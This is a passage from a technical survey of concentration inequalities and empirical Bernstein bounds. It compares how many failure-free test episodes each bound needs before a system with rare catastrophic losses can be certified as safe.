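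## 2002–2026: McDiarmid's inequality without a hard limit on differences

As the worked example showed, the bound from McDiarmid's inequality depends on the largest change that replacing one case could cause, however unlikely that change is.

Since 2002, mathematicians have relaxed the hard limit on differences in two ways. One allows the limit to fail on a small set of atypical samples. The other replaces it with a tail norm, which measures how fast large differences become improbable. Both have led to useful theorems, but to apply either to a rare catastrophe, the tester must know roughly how often it happens.

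### Differences that are small for most samples

Samuel Kutin proposed the first relaxation in a 2002 technical report, and Kutin and Niyogi restate it. Under Kutin's condition, replacing the i-th case in a random sample with another randomly drawn case changes the function by at most c, except with a small probability γ. No replacement may ever change it by more than b, which can be much larger than c.

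The simplest version of the theorem sets c = λ/n and requires γ to be at most exp(−Kn) for some positive K. Then, if n is large enough and t small enough,

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 4 exp(−nt²/(40λ²)).

The exponent is 1/80 of the one in McDiarmid's inequality with every difference at most λ/n. The large limit b does not appear in the exponent and affects only how large n and how small t must be for the bound to hold.

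Kutin and Niyogi needed this theorem for algorithms that lack uniform stability. One of their examples learns a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. It puts the cut-off between the highest training measurement labelled "no" and the lowest labelled "yes", at a point that depends on the average of all the training measurements. Changing any one of these moves the cut-off slightly, which changes the zero-one loss on some measurement near it. The algorithm is therefore not uniformly stable, although it learns well.

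Kutin and Niyogi therefore proposed training stability, which considers only the cases in the sample and the one swapped in. The model's loss on the new case must hardly depend on whether that case was in the sample, and the swap must hardly change the average loss on the other cases. Each requirement may fail with a small probability. They proved that training stability guarantees an exponential bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk. In Valiant's PAC setting, it is also necessary for learning to be possible.

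Their proof still depends on the range of the loss. It bounds the expected gap by β + γM, where β is the small change that stability allows, γ is the probability of an exception and M is the largest loss. If M is 1,000,000, keeping γM below 0.1 requires γ to be below 10⁻⁷, which is also the largest catastrophe probability that the tester in the worked example can accept. The simple version of Kutin's theorem also requires γ to shrink exponentially as the sample grows. The catastrophe loss does not meet this requirement, because the probability that a swap adds or removes a catastrophe is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at any sample size.

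### Combes's theorem and the missing part of the mean

*An extension of McDiarmid's inequality* (Combes, 2015) removed b. The user of the theorem chooses a set of typical samples. The probability that a sample falls outside this set is r, and the mean of f over typical samples is m. The values of f on two typical samples may differ by at most the sum of the limits cᵢ for the positions where the samples differ. Outside the typical set, f can take any value.

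Applying McDiarmid's inequality only to typical samples usually fails, because restricting to them makes the cases dependent. For example, if a typical sample is one with at most one catastrophe, a catastrophe in the first episode rules out any in the others.

Combes instead builds a new function g that equals f on typical samples and has limited differences everywhere. For any sample x, g(x) is the smallest value, over all typical samples y, of

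f(y) + the sum of cᵢ over the positions where x and y differ.

If x is itself typical, choosing y = x gives f(x), and the condition on f ensures that no other choice gives less. Changing the i-th case of x changes each of these sums by at most cᵢ, so it also changes g by at most cᵢ. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to g. If C is the sum of all the cᵢ, g never exceeds m + C, so its expectation is at most m + rC. Adding the probability r of an untypical sample gives, for any ε above rC,

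P(f − m ≥ ε) ≤ r + exp(−2(ε − rC)²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The same bound holds for the probability that f is at least ε below m.

In the worked example, let f be the empirical risk over a million episodes, and call a sample typical if it contains no catastrophe. Then r is about 0.01, each cᵢ is 1/n and C is 1. The probability that the empirical risk is 0.1 or more below m is at most about 0.01. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.1 required 1.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes, but here a million seem to be plenty.

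But m is the average loss of episodes without a catastrophe. The true risk, μ, exceeds m by about 10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01, and the tester wanted to know this difference. If each catastrophe had a loss of 10¹² instead, r, m and the theorem's bound would stay the same, but the true risk would exceed m by 10,000.

Combes gives a counterexample showing that no theorem of this kind can use μ in place of m. Let f be 2ⁿ if n fair coins all come up tails and 0 otherwise. If the typical set contains every outcome except all tails, f is always 0 on it, so m is 0, while μ is 1. With 30 coins, f is about a billion with probability about one in a billion and 0 otherwise, so it is never close to its mean.

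If the absolute value of f never exceeds F, then |μ − m| is at most 2rF. For the coins, this limit is 2 and the true difference is 1. In the worked example, F is 1,000,000, the average loss if every episode were a catastrophe. The limit is therefore about 20,000, while the true difference is 0.01. A larger sample raises the limit because it is more likely to contain a catastrophe.

Combes points out that earlier inequalities, including Kutin's, give no useful bound when b is very large, and calls this an artefact. That criticism is fair for deviations from m, but Kutin's inequality concerns deviations from the true mean, which depends on how large the function can get outside the typical set. To use r = 0.01 in Combes's theorem, a tester must already know that a million episodes will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe.

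### Tail norms

A normal variable has no largest value, but values far from its mean are so improbable that averages of normal variables behave very well. Tail norms extend this to other variables. The review by Zhang and Chen (2020), *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference*, collects the definitions. A variable Z with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if, for every number s,

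E[exp(sZ)] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2).

The right-hand side is the exponential moment of a normal variable with variance σ². Applying Chernoff's method to the average of n such variables then gives a sample size of 2σ² ln(1/δ)/ε². The proxy σ² is never smaller than the true variance. By Hoeffding's lemma, every loss with range B has a proxy of B²/4, which gives Hoeffding's sample size again.

The sub-Gaussian norm measures the same property through moments. If ‖Z‖ₖ is the k-th root of the expectation of |Z|ᵏ, the sub-Gaussian norm is the largest value of ‖Z‖ₖ/√k over all k above 1, and the sub-exponential norm is the largest value of ‖Z‖ₖ/k. When the sub-Gaussian norm is finite, the probability that |Z| exceeds z falls at least as fast as exp(−z²/K²) for some K. When only the sub-exponential norm is finite, it falls at least as fast as exp(−z/K). Exponentially distributed waiting times are sub-exponential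 but not sub-Gaussian, because their exponential moment becomes infinite once s reaches 1 divided by the average wait.

In 2014 Aryeh Kontorovich used this idea to extend McDiarmid's inequality to cases that can be arbitrarily far apart. His version uses the sub-Gaussian diameter, which is defined by drawing two cases independently and giving the distance between them a random plus or minus sign. The diameter is the square root of the smallest variance proxy for this signed distance. For functions that change by no more than the distance a case moves, the squared diameters play the role of the cᵢ². Kontorovich used the inequality to study the stability of learning algorithms.

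Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, covered general functions and heavier tails. Hold every case fixed except the k-th, so that f varies only with that case, and subtract its mean. Let vₖ be the largest sub-Gaussian norm of the result over all choices of the fixed cases, and let uₖ be the largest sub-exponential norm. In slightly simplified form, their first two theorems are

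P(f − E[f] > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(32e Σvₖ²)) and
P(f − E[f] > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(4e² Σuₖ² + 2et max uₖ)).

The second has the same shape as Bernstein's inequality, with one term for small deviations and another for large ones. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance in its first term, however, and the sub-exponential norm can be far larger than the standard deviation. The third theorem narrows this gap. Take two numbers a and b above 1 with 1/a + 1/b = 1, and let wₖ be the largest value of the moment ‖·‖ of order 2a. Then

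P(f − E[f] > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2 Σwₖ² + 2ebt max uₖ)).

As a approaches 1, wₖ approaches the standard deviation, but b grows without limit, so the theorem never quite becomes Bernstein's inequality.

### Rarity buys only a logarithm

For a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with p below one half, the smallest possible variance proxy is

σ² = (1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1 − p)/p)).

The proxy σ² cannot be smaller because the bound that defines it holds with equality at s = 2 ln((1 − p)/p). At that s, the logarithm of the exponential moment, after subtracting the mean, is (1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p), which equals σ²s²/2. At p = 10⁻⁸ the formula gives σ² = 0.027, compared with 0.25 from Hoeffding's lemma and a true variance of 10⁻⁸.

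This is because the proxy has to be the variance of a normal curve wide enough to allow a jump of size B with probability about p. Setting exp(−B²/(2σ²)) equal to p gives σ² = B²/(2 ln(1/p)), which is the same formula when p is small. In the worked example, the curve's standard deviation is about 165,000, compared with 100 for the catastrophe loss.

The tester therefore needs 1.6 × 10¹³ episodes, about a ninth of Hoeffding's number. If the catastrophe were a million times rarer, with p = 10⁻¹⁴, the tester would still need 9.3 × 10¹² episodes. The sub-Gaussian diameter of this loss is almost equal to the square root of its variance proxy, so Kontorovich's inequality doesn't help either.

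Maurer and Pontil's first theorem requires 2.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, more than Hoeffding's inequality, because its constant 32e outweighs the gain from rarity. They also prove that a mean-zero variable whose size never exceeds 1, and exceeds p with probability at most p, has a sub-exponential norm of at most 2/(e ln(1/p)). Their second theorem requires 1.4 × 10¹³ episodes with this limit and 3.5 × 10¹² with the exact norm.

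The logarithm is more useful when the range is 1 and there are many models. Maurer and Pontil consider e^d variables that are all nearly constant, with p = e^(−d). The union bound introduces a factor of about d, but the norm of each variable shrinks as 1/d, so a sample of order d is enough to estimate all the variables together.

The third theorem gives a much better bound because its main term uses a moment of fixed order. With a = b = 2, this is the fourth moment, and the tester needs 6 × 10¹⁰ episodes. The best choice, with a about 1.09, reduces this to about 67 million. But all these numbers use p = 10⁻⁸ to calculate the norms and moments. As with the known variance in Bernstein's inequality, a tester who already knew p would have little need for the test.

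### A variance form for biased variables

A version of McDiarmid's inequality for rare events comes from research on quantum computing. *Limitations of Local Quantum Algorithms on Random Max-k-XOR and Beyond* (Chou, Love and colleagues, 2022) studies random problems that include very few of the possible constraints. Whether each constraint is present is a variable that nearly always has the same value, and the ordinary inequality doesn't use this fact.

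Their version assumes that the cases are independent draws from one finite set and that a particular outcome has probability 1 − p. If changing one case never changes f by more than c, then

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²/(2np(2 − p)c² + 2cε/3)).

Like McDiarmid's proof, this one tracks how an observer revises a forecast of f. Each revision is at most c in size, but this proof also bounds its variance. With probability p the case is unusual, and the squared revision is at most c². Otherwise the case is the usual one, which the observer almost expected, so the revision is small. Adding the two parts gives a variance of at most p(2 − p)c², and a Bernstein-type inequality for sequences of revisions then gives the final bound.

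With c = B/n, the worked example requires 3.9 × 10⁷ episodes for a two-sided bound. In the usual case the revision is at most pc, so its square is much smaller than the value used in the proof. Using the smaller value would nearly halve the variance term and reduce the total to about 3.2 × 10⁷ episodes.

The assumption suits the catastrophe part of the loss, which is 0 in almost every episode. Ordinary losses vary between episodes and have no dominant outcome, so the tester would have to bound them separately. Unlike Bernstein's inequality, the result also covers functions that are not averages, such as the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over a finite class of models. Here p is the probability that at least one model in the class causes a catastrophe.

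### Losses with a heavy tail on one side

A finite tail norm limits large values both above and below the mean, but a safety claim about non-negative losses needs protection in only one direction, as in Maurer's one-sided inequality. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, October 2026) uses this asymmetry to prove a theorem for functions that have an upper limit but may have no lower one. The negative of the empirical risk is such a function, because it is never above zero when losses are non-negative.

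The theorem concerns the distance between f and the highest value it could reach if one case changed. For some exponent a above 1 and at most 2, the expected a-th powers of these distances must have a limited sum. For the average of n independent, non-negative losses with the same distribution, the result is

P(risk − empirical risk ≥ t) ≤ exp(−((a − 1)/a) · n · t^(a/(a−1)) / (E[Xᵃ])^(1/(a−1))).

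With a = 2, this is Maurer's inequality. With a smaller a, it works even when the variance is infinite. Suppose every loss is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−1.6). The variance is infinite, but E[X^1.5] is 16, so with a = 1.5 about 2.3 million cases are enough for a margin of ε = 0.1. The required sample grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for a = 2.

Eshima and colleagues credit Aminian with proving the same bound for averages earlier in 2026, and extend it to other functions, including the largest gap over an infinite class of models with finite Rademacher complexity. They also explain why the upper limit is necessary. With heavy tails in both directions, a large deviation usually comes from a single extreme observation, whose probability falls only as a power of its size. In that setting, a 2026 inequality by Lei and colleagues gives a bound that falls only as a power of t.

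The table compares these bounds for the catastrophe part of the loss in the worked example.

| Bound | What the tester must know in advance | Episodes for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid or Hoeffding | range | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Maurer and Pontil, sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian norm | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Best variance proxy | range and p | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Maurer and Pontil, sub-exponential | sub-exponential norm | 3.5 × 10¹² |
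| Maurer and Pontil, third theorem, a = 2 | fourth moment and sub-exponential norm | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Maurer and Pontil, third theorem, best a | a moment of order about 2.2 and sub-exponential norm | 6.7 × 10⁷ |
| Chou and colleagues, two-sided | range and p | 3.9 × 10⁷ |
| Eshima and colleagues, a = 2 | second moment | 6.0 × 10⁶ |
| Failure-free limit | range | 3.0 × 10⁷ |

The bounds in the first and last rows require only the range. The failure-free limit also requires a sample without a catastrophe, but it is tighter than every other bound in the table except the one that assumes a second moment.

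### Where tail norms help

Tail norms are useful for quantities that have no maximum but are rarely far from their mean. McDiarmid's inequality gives no bound for these quantities because the limit cᵢ is infinite. According to Maurer and Pontil, each case in many machine learning problems is the sum of a signal of limited size and noise that may be unbounded but has a small sub-exponential norm.

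They use this to extend the Rademacher bound. Suppose that moving a case by a distance d changes the loss of any model in the class by at most Ld. If n is at least ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the confidence term, which was B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), becomes

16e · L · (sub-exponential norm of the size of a case) · √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The theorem covers linear regression with unbounded inputs and outputs, where the error of a prediction can be arbitrarily large. The constant is large. If L is 1 and the size of a case has an exponential distribution with mean 1, bringing this term down to 0.1 takes about 570,000 cases.

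As with uniform stability, a steep loss makes the bound useless. A loss that rises by 1,000,000 over a distance of 0.01 has an L of 100 million.

Birrell (2026), in *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality*, gives the example of score-based generative models, which produce images and other data by learning to remove random noise. During training, the developer deliberately adds normally distributed noise to each example, and can reuse the example with many different draws. The effect of a single draw on the training objective has no upper limit, and it depends on the example, which may also be unbounded. Earlier versions of McDiarmid's inequality did not cover this combination.

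Birrell's version allows the limit for a noise draw to depend on the training example. Birrell splits that limit into parts and measures each with a suitable tail norm. As the number of draws per example grows, the bound approaches the one that would hold if the developer averaged over all possible noise. Birrell notes that the original inequality has better constants when all differences have a fixed limit.

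### Checking a tail norm against data

In Birrell's application, the developer chose the distribution of the noise and therefore knows its tail norm. For the losses of an AI system in use, a tester would have to estimate the norm from the sample, and a sample cannot provide a valid upper limit on it.

Consider two systems with the same ordinary losses between 0 and 1. The first never causes a catastrophe, so the sub-Gaussian norm of its loss is at most 1. The second causes one with probability 10⁻⁸ per episode, with a loss of 1,000,000, which raises the norm to about 100,000. A million episodes of the second system usually contain no catastrophe, and the tester then sees the same data the first system would have produced. Any method that correctly gives a norm of at most 1 for the first system will therefore usually give the same for the second. With that norm, Maurer and Pontil's first theorem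 would require at most 26,000 episodes for a margin of 0.1, but with the true norm it requires 2.6 × 10¹⁴.

A larger sample does not solve the problem, because a catastrophe can always be rarer and cause a larger loss. If the tester knows that no loss exceeds B, a failure-free sample limits the norm, since it shows that p is at most about 3/n. But multiplying that limit on p by B directly limits the catastrophe's contribution to the risk, and going through the norm gives a looser limit.

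A single enormous loss in the sample is strong evidence that the norm is large, but showing that the norm is small requires an assumption about losses nobody has seen. PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses often rely on a similar assumption about the tail.

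## 2007–2009: Empirical Bernstein bounds and sample variance penalization

A sample cannot give a valid upper limit on a tail norm, but it can give one on the variance if the tester knows the largest possible loss B. Between 2007 and 2009, researchers used this fact to derive empirical Bernstein bounds, which are versions of Bernstein's inequality that a tester can calculate from the range and the data alone. In the worked example, the best known of these bounds requires 86 million failure-free episodes, compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for Hoeffding's inequality and the failure-free limit of 30 million.

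The bounds use the sample variance V, which is half the average squared difference between two sampled losses. Replacing the true variance σ² with V in Bernstein's inequality does not give a valid bound, because V is sometimes too small by chance. For example, a system with a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁶ often runs for a million episodes without one. The catastrophe part of the loss then has a sample variance of zero, although its true variance is a million. A valid bound needs an extra term to allow for such samples.

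### Bandits and stopping rules

Jean-Yves Audibert, Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári published a bound of this kind in 2007 for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. A common strategy is to calculate an upper limit on each machine's average payout and play the machine with the highest limit. If the limits come from Hoeffding's inequality, the gambler needs many plays to rule out a poor machine, even one that pays almost the same amount every time. With limits that use the observed variance, the gambler can rule out such a machine much sooner.

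Their inequality differs from Bernstein's in three ways (Audibert, 2010, *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*). The sample variance replaces the true variance, ln(3/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), and the range term has a factor of 3 instead of 1/3. The last two changes make the range term about twelve times as large at 95% confidence.

In 2008 Volodymyr Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert used the inequality to stop sampling as soon as the estimate was guaranteed to be within a chosen percentage of the true mean. This requires a bound that stays valid when the tester checks the data after every case. Audibert and colleagues obtained one using an argument by the probabilist David Freedman.

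Estimating a catastrophe's contribution to the risk to within 10% of its true value requires, for the variance term alone, a sample with about 800 expected catastrophes, which is 8 × 10¹⁰ episodes in the worked example. The estimate is zero until the first catastrophe, so the rule can't stop before then. Showing only that the risk is below a fixed level takes far less data.

Researchers later applied empirical Bernstein bounds to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) is one example.

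### The bound and its proof

In 2009 Maurer and Pontil proved the version that most people now use. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators*, restate it for independent losses between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ empirical risk + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The first step of the proof shows that the sample standard deviation, √V, is rarely far below the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

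σ ≤ √V + B √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

McDiarmid's inequality could also limit the error in V, but it would treat every case as if replacing it could have the largest possible effect. In fact, replacing a case lowers V substantially only if that case lies far from the others, and a sample with a small V contains few such cases. Maurer and Pontil make this precise for B = 1. Replacing one case lowers nV by at most 1, and the squares of the largest possible reductions, added up over all cases, come to at most n/(n − 1) times nV itself. A theorem about quantities with this property, called self-bounding, then gives

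P(nV falls t or more below its expectation) ≤ exp(−t²(n − 1)/(2nE)),

where E is the expectation of nV. McDiarmid's inequality would have n/4 in place of E. For a loss that is 1 with probability 10⁻⁸ and 0 otherwise, E is about n/100,000,000, so the self-bounding theorem allows much smaller errors. Solving the inequality for σ gives the limit above.

The second step inserts this limit into Bennett's inequality. The union bound gives each of the two statements a failure probability of δ/2, so ln(2/δ) appears in the result. Bennett's inequality contributes B ln(2/δ)/(3n) to the range term, and the allowance for error in √V contributes at most another 2B ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Together they give the factor 7/3, so about six sevenths of the range term comes from not knowing the variance.

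Seldin says that having to estimate the variance loosens the bound relatively little, and that Gao and Zhou slightly improved the bound in 2013 by replacing n − 1 with n in the last term. Seldin also sets students an exercise with a simpler proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the variance. The proof pairs the cases, because half the squared difference between two independent losses has expectation σ². Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error in the average over all pairs. The resulting bound has an additional term, √2 · B(ln(2/δ)/n)^(3/4), which shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

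In the worked example, this version needs 1.3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free episodes, about 150 times as many as Maurer and Pontil's bound. Seldin describes this version as slightly weaker, which is fair when B is 1.

### Sample variance penalization

The margin in an empirical Bernstein bound depends on the model, unlike Hoeffding's. For a finite class H, the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2|H|/δ), and the resulting bound is lowest for a model with both a low average loss and a small variance.

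Maurer and Pontil turned this into a learning method, sample variance penalization. It chooses the model with the lowest value of

empirical risk + λ √(V/n),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary empirical risk minimization, which ignores the variance.

The penalty helps because the learner is choosing among many models. A single model's noisy empirical risk is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of many empirical risks is more likely to be low by luck if it comes from a model whose losses vary a lot.

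Maurer and Pontil prove a limit on the chosen model's excess risk over the best model, f\*. For losses between 0 and B and a suitable λ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ √(32σ\*² ln(3M/δ)/n) + 22B ln(3M/δ)/(n − 1).

Here σ\*² is the variance of the loss of f\*, and M measures the size of the class. For a finite class, M is at most 10|H|. The proof uses the chosen model's penalized score being no higher than that of f\*. If the loss of f\* is constant, only the last term remains, and the excess risk shrinks as 1/n.

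The theorem requires only that the loss of f\* have a small variance, not that the Bernstein condition hold. But its constants are large. For 500 models in the worked example, it requires about 2.8 billion episodes even if the loss of f\* never varies.

#### An example with two models

One model always has a loss of exactly 1/2. The other has a loss of 0 or 1, with an average of 1/2 + g, so its risk is higher by g. Empirical risk minimization picks the worse model whenever that model's average loss on the sample falls below 1/2. This happens about 2% of the time with 10,000 cases and g = 0.01, and also with a million cases and g = 0.001.

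For every sample size, there is therefore a problem where empirical risk minimization has the same small probability of choosing a model about 1/√n worse than the best one, so no bound that shrinks faster can hold for this method. Sample variance penalization picks the worse model only if that model's average loss on the sample falls below 1/2 by more than the penalty. With λ = 2.5, this happens about three times in a million in both cases. Maurer and Pontil's theorem guarantees a rate of 1/n here because the better model has zero variance.

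#### The toy experiment

Maurer and Pontil call this example very artificial, so they also ran a simulation with 500 models. Each model's loss took two equally likely values, a − b and a + b. They drew the risk a at random between 1/4 and 3/4 and the standard deviation b between 0 and 1/4. They compared λ = 0 with λ = 2.5 on samples of 10 to 500 cases, averaging over 10,000 randomly generated problems.

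The penalized method had a consistently lower excess risk, but the advantage was small compared with the risk of the best models, which was about 1/4. The design also favours the penalty, because a and b are independent, which makes a steady model as likely to be good as an erratic one. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that the penalty would hurt if better models had larger variances, though they consider this somewhat unnatural.

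Maurer and Pontil recommend sample variance penalization when even the best models have substantial risk and some of them have very small loss variance. If the best model's risk is close to zero, its loss variance is small anyway, and empirical risk minimization does just as well.

#### How the penalty treats catastrophes

A single catastrophe in n episodes raises the empirical risk by B/n. It also raises the sample variance V to about B²/n, so √(V/n) is about B/n. The penalized score therefore rises by about (1 + λ)B/n. With λ = 2.5, one observed catastrophe adds about as much to the score as 3.5 catastrophes would add to the empirical risk.

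A catastrophe that never occurs in the sample doesn't affect the sample mean or variance, so the penalty can favour the more dangerous model. Suppose two models are each tested on a million episodes. The safe model has an average loss of 0.3000 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its rival has an average of 0.3003 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but it has a 10⁻⁶ chance per episode of causing a catastrophe with a loss of about 10⁶, and none occurred in the test. Empirical risk minimization chooses the safe model. With λ = 2.5, the penalized scores are 0.3010 for the safe model and about 0.3006 for the rival, so sample variance penalization chooses the rival, whose true risk is about 1.3.

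#### Later versions

The penalty √(V/n) can make training difficult, because standard algorithms reliably minimize convex functions, and adding the penalty to a convex loss does not generally give a convex function. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, replaced the penalty with a convex substitute from distributionally robust optimization, which limits how far the sample can be reweighted and chooses the model with the lowest average loss under the least favourable reweighting allowed. Their method has faster rates than empirical risk minimization in some situations, and it performed better on new cases in several classification problems.

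Reweighting can make an observed catastrophe count more, but it cannot add one that is missing from the sample. Other researchers have applied variance penalties to data that already carry weights, where a few large weights can dominate the average.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas use Maurer and Pontil's two-step proof for averages of matrices and similar infinite-dimensional objects. They estimate the variance from the data, but the user must still know in advance how large a single observation can be. They do not cover unbounded observations.

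### How the intervals perform in practice

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared several kinds of confidence interval on 24 medical imaging tasks with 19 models per task. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results, drew 10,000 artificial samples from it at each sample size, and measured the intervals' width and how often they contained the true value.

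One of their measures was the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well a computer's outline of an organ or tumour overlaps with a reference outline. Its median standard deviation was 0.22, and at that value the empirical Bernstein interval is wider than Hoeffding's until the sample reaches about 200 cases.

André and colleagues also compared both with the t-interval, the standard textbook method, which assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. At 2,000 cases, the empirical Bernstein interval is still more than twice as wide as the t-interval. As the sample grows, the ratio of their widths approaches 1.51, so the empirical Bernstein interval needs 2.28 times as many cases as the t-interval for the same width. Hoeffding's interval needs about ten times as many.

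These sample sizes matter because the median number of test cases in one set of 2023 papers on medical image segmentation was 62. With 62 cases and a standard deviation of 0.22, the formulas give interval widths of about 0.50 for empirical Bernstein, 0.34 for Hoeffding and 0.11 for the t-interval. The empirical Bernstein interval covers half the scale, so it is not much use for comparing models.

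For a system without rare extreme losses, the t-interval is usually more practical than the empirical Bernstein bound, although its confidence level is not guaranteed. In the study, with only 10 cases, it contained the true average Dice score 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) and related work provide intervals that keep the guarantee and are much tighter than empirical Bernstein bounds.

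Confidence intervals for accuracy can be unreliable when errors are rare. In one of the study's tasks, 98% of the skin images belonged to the same class, and several models were right about 98% of the time. For such a model, a test set of 50 images contains no errors about a third of the time. The percentile bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed cases, then gives an interval containing only 100%. For six of these models, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy only 57–59% of the time. The t-interval also shrinks to a single point when every case has the same result. André and colleagues warn that such intervals hide the uncertainty about unobserved cases.

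The empirical Bernstein interval has a positive width even when the sample variance V is zero, because its range term remains. After 50 images without an error, the two-sided form the study used still allows an error rate of up to 21%. The exact binomial method allows up to 7% at the same confidence level.

### What zero sample variance shows

For the catastrophe part of the loss, a failure-free sample has an empirical risk of zero and a sample variance of zero. Maurer and Pontil's bound then reduces to

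risk ≤ 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

With B = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.1, this requires 8.6 × 10⁷ episodes. The table compares it with other bounds that use only the range and a failure-free sample.

| Bound | Limit on the risk after 1 million failure-free episodes | Failure-free episodes for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,224 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Empirical Bernstein, Seldin's simple proof | 120 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
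| Empirical Bernstein, Audibert and colleagues | 12.3 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| Empirical Bernstein, Maurer and Pontil | 8.6 | 8.6 × 10⁷ |
| Failure-free limit | 3.0 | 3.0 × 10⁷ |

The true variance can be positive even when the sample variance is zero. After 8.6 × 10⁷ failure-free episodes, the first step of the proof bounds the standard deviation of the catastrophe loss at about 293 with 97.5% confidence, while the true value in the worked example is 100. Since the variance of this loss is almost exactly pB² when p is small, this means p is at most about 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is twice the exact binomial bound at the same confidence level.

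Zero variance by itself also doesn't show that the system is safe, since a system that caused a catastrophe in every episode would have a sample variance of zero too. The bound differs for the two systems because it includes the empirical risk, which would be zero for the first and a million for the second.

The longer test also fails more good systems. A system with p = 10⁻⁸ has a 42% chance of completing 86 million episodes without a catastrophe, and a 74% chance of completing the 30 million episodes of the exact test. After one catastrophe, the empirical Bernstein limit on the risk rises from 8.6B/n to 12.3B/n, and the exact limit from 3.0B/n to 4.7B/n. The ratio between the two limits shrinks as catastrophes accumulate. With ten catastrophes, the limits are 27B/n and 17B/n, and with a hundred they are 136B/n and 118B/n.

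For a loss that is either 0 or B, the exact method is therefore always better. The empirical Bernstein bound has an advantage when ordinary and catastrophic losses are mixed, because it accounts for how little the ordinary losses vary. After 86 million failure-free episodes with an average ordinary loss of 0.3, the margin is 0.17 for the kl bound and 0.10 for the empirical Bernstein bound, which does not require the tester to split the loss into two parts.

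At 95% confidence, a margin of ε requires at least 8.6B/ε episodes for the range term and 7.4V/ε² for the variance term. The bound therefore avoids most of the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality if the number of episodes is well above B/ε and the variance is at most about Bε. If every catastrophe has the same loss, the variance meets this condition when catastrophes add at most ε to the risk, which is true of any system the tester would want to approve.

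If the system causes a catastrophe in half its episodes, the variance term alone requires 1.8 × 10¹⁴ episodes, slightly more than Hoeffding's inequality does. If the sample is smaller than B/ε, the bound is too loose to be useful, even when the observed losses don't vary. For example, a million episodes with no catastrophe and identical losses give a bound of 8.6, which is 86 times what the tester can accept.

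## 2010–2016: Cost-weighted and importance-weighted losses

The bounds so far treated the range B of the losses as fixed. Researchers often multiply each loss by a weight, because some errors do more harm than others or because the sample does not resemble deployment. The weight multiplies the range too, so a weight of 1,000 has the same effect on a bound as a loss of 1,000. Weights below 1 shrink the range, and a tester who can generate catastrophic situations on purpose can use them to greatly reduce the required sample size.

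### Errors with different costs

Cost-sensitive learning deals with errors that are not equally bad. Its basic rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For the fire alarm in the cheaper house, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm 2,000, the rule is to call the fire brigade when the probability of a fire is above about 1 in 1,500. A developer can train an ordinary model to estimate that probability and then apply the threshold. But the cost of the resulting decisions still ranges up to 3,000,000 kroner, and any bound on the average cost still depends on that range.

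Suppose a screening program looks for a disease that one patient in 1,000 has. The loss is 1,000 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. With 100,000 patients and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9, while a program that is wrong about every patient has a risk of only 2. If both errors had a loss of 1, the margin would be 0.004. With the unequal losses, 100,000 patients give the same margin that a tenth of a patient would give with equal losses.

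Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe proposed a way around this in 2003. Their method keeps each case with a probability proportional to its cost and counts every error equally. In this example, the developer keeps all of the roughly 100 sick patients and one in 1,000 of the healthy ones, about 200 patients. The program's error rate on these patients, multiplied by the average cost of 2, has the same expectation as the original risk. Hoeffding's margin is now 0.17, because the range is 1 again.

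Discarding 99.8% of the data makes the margin 22 times smaller. A case's cost now determines its chance of staying in the sample, so the required sample grows in proportion to B rather than B². As with the failure-free limit, it cannot grow more slowly than B, because a costly case has to occur before the developer can keep it.

### Importance weights

The second kind of weight corrects for a sample that comes from the wrong source. A bank that wants to predict defaults, for example, has records only for customers to whom it granted credit. Let P(x) be the probability of a case x in deployment and Q(x) its probability in the sample. The importance weight is

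w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

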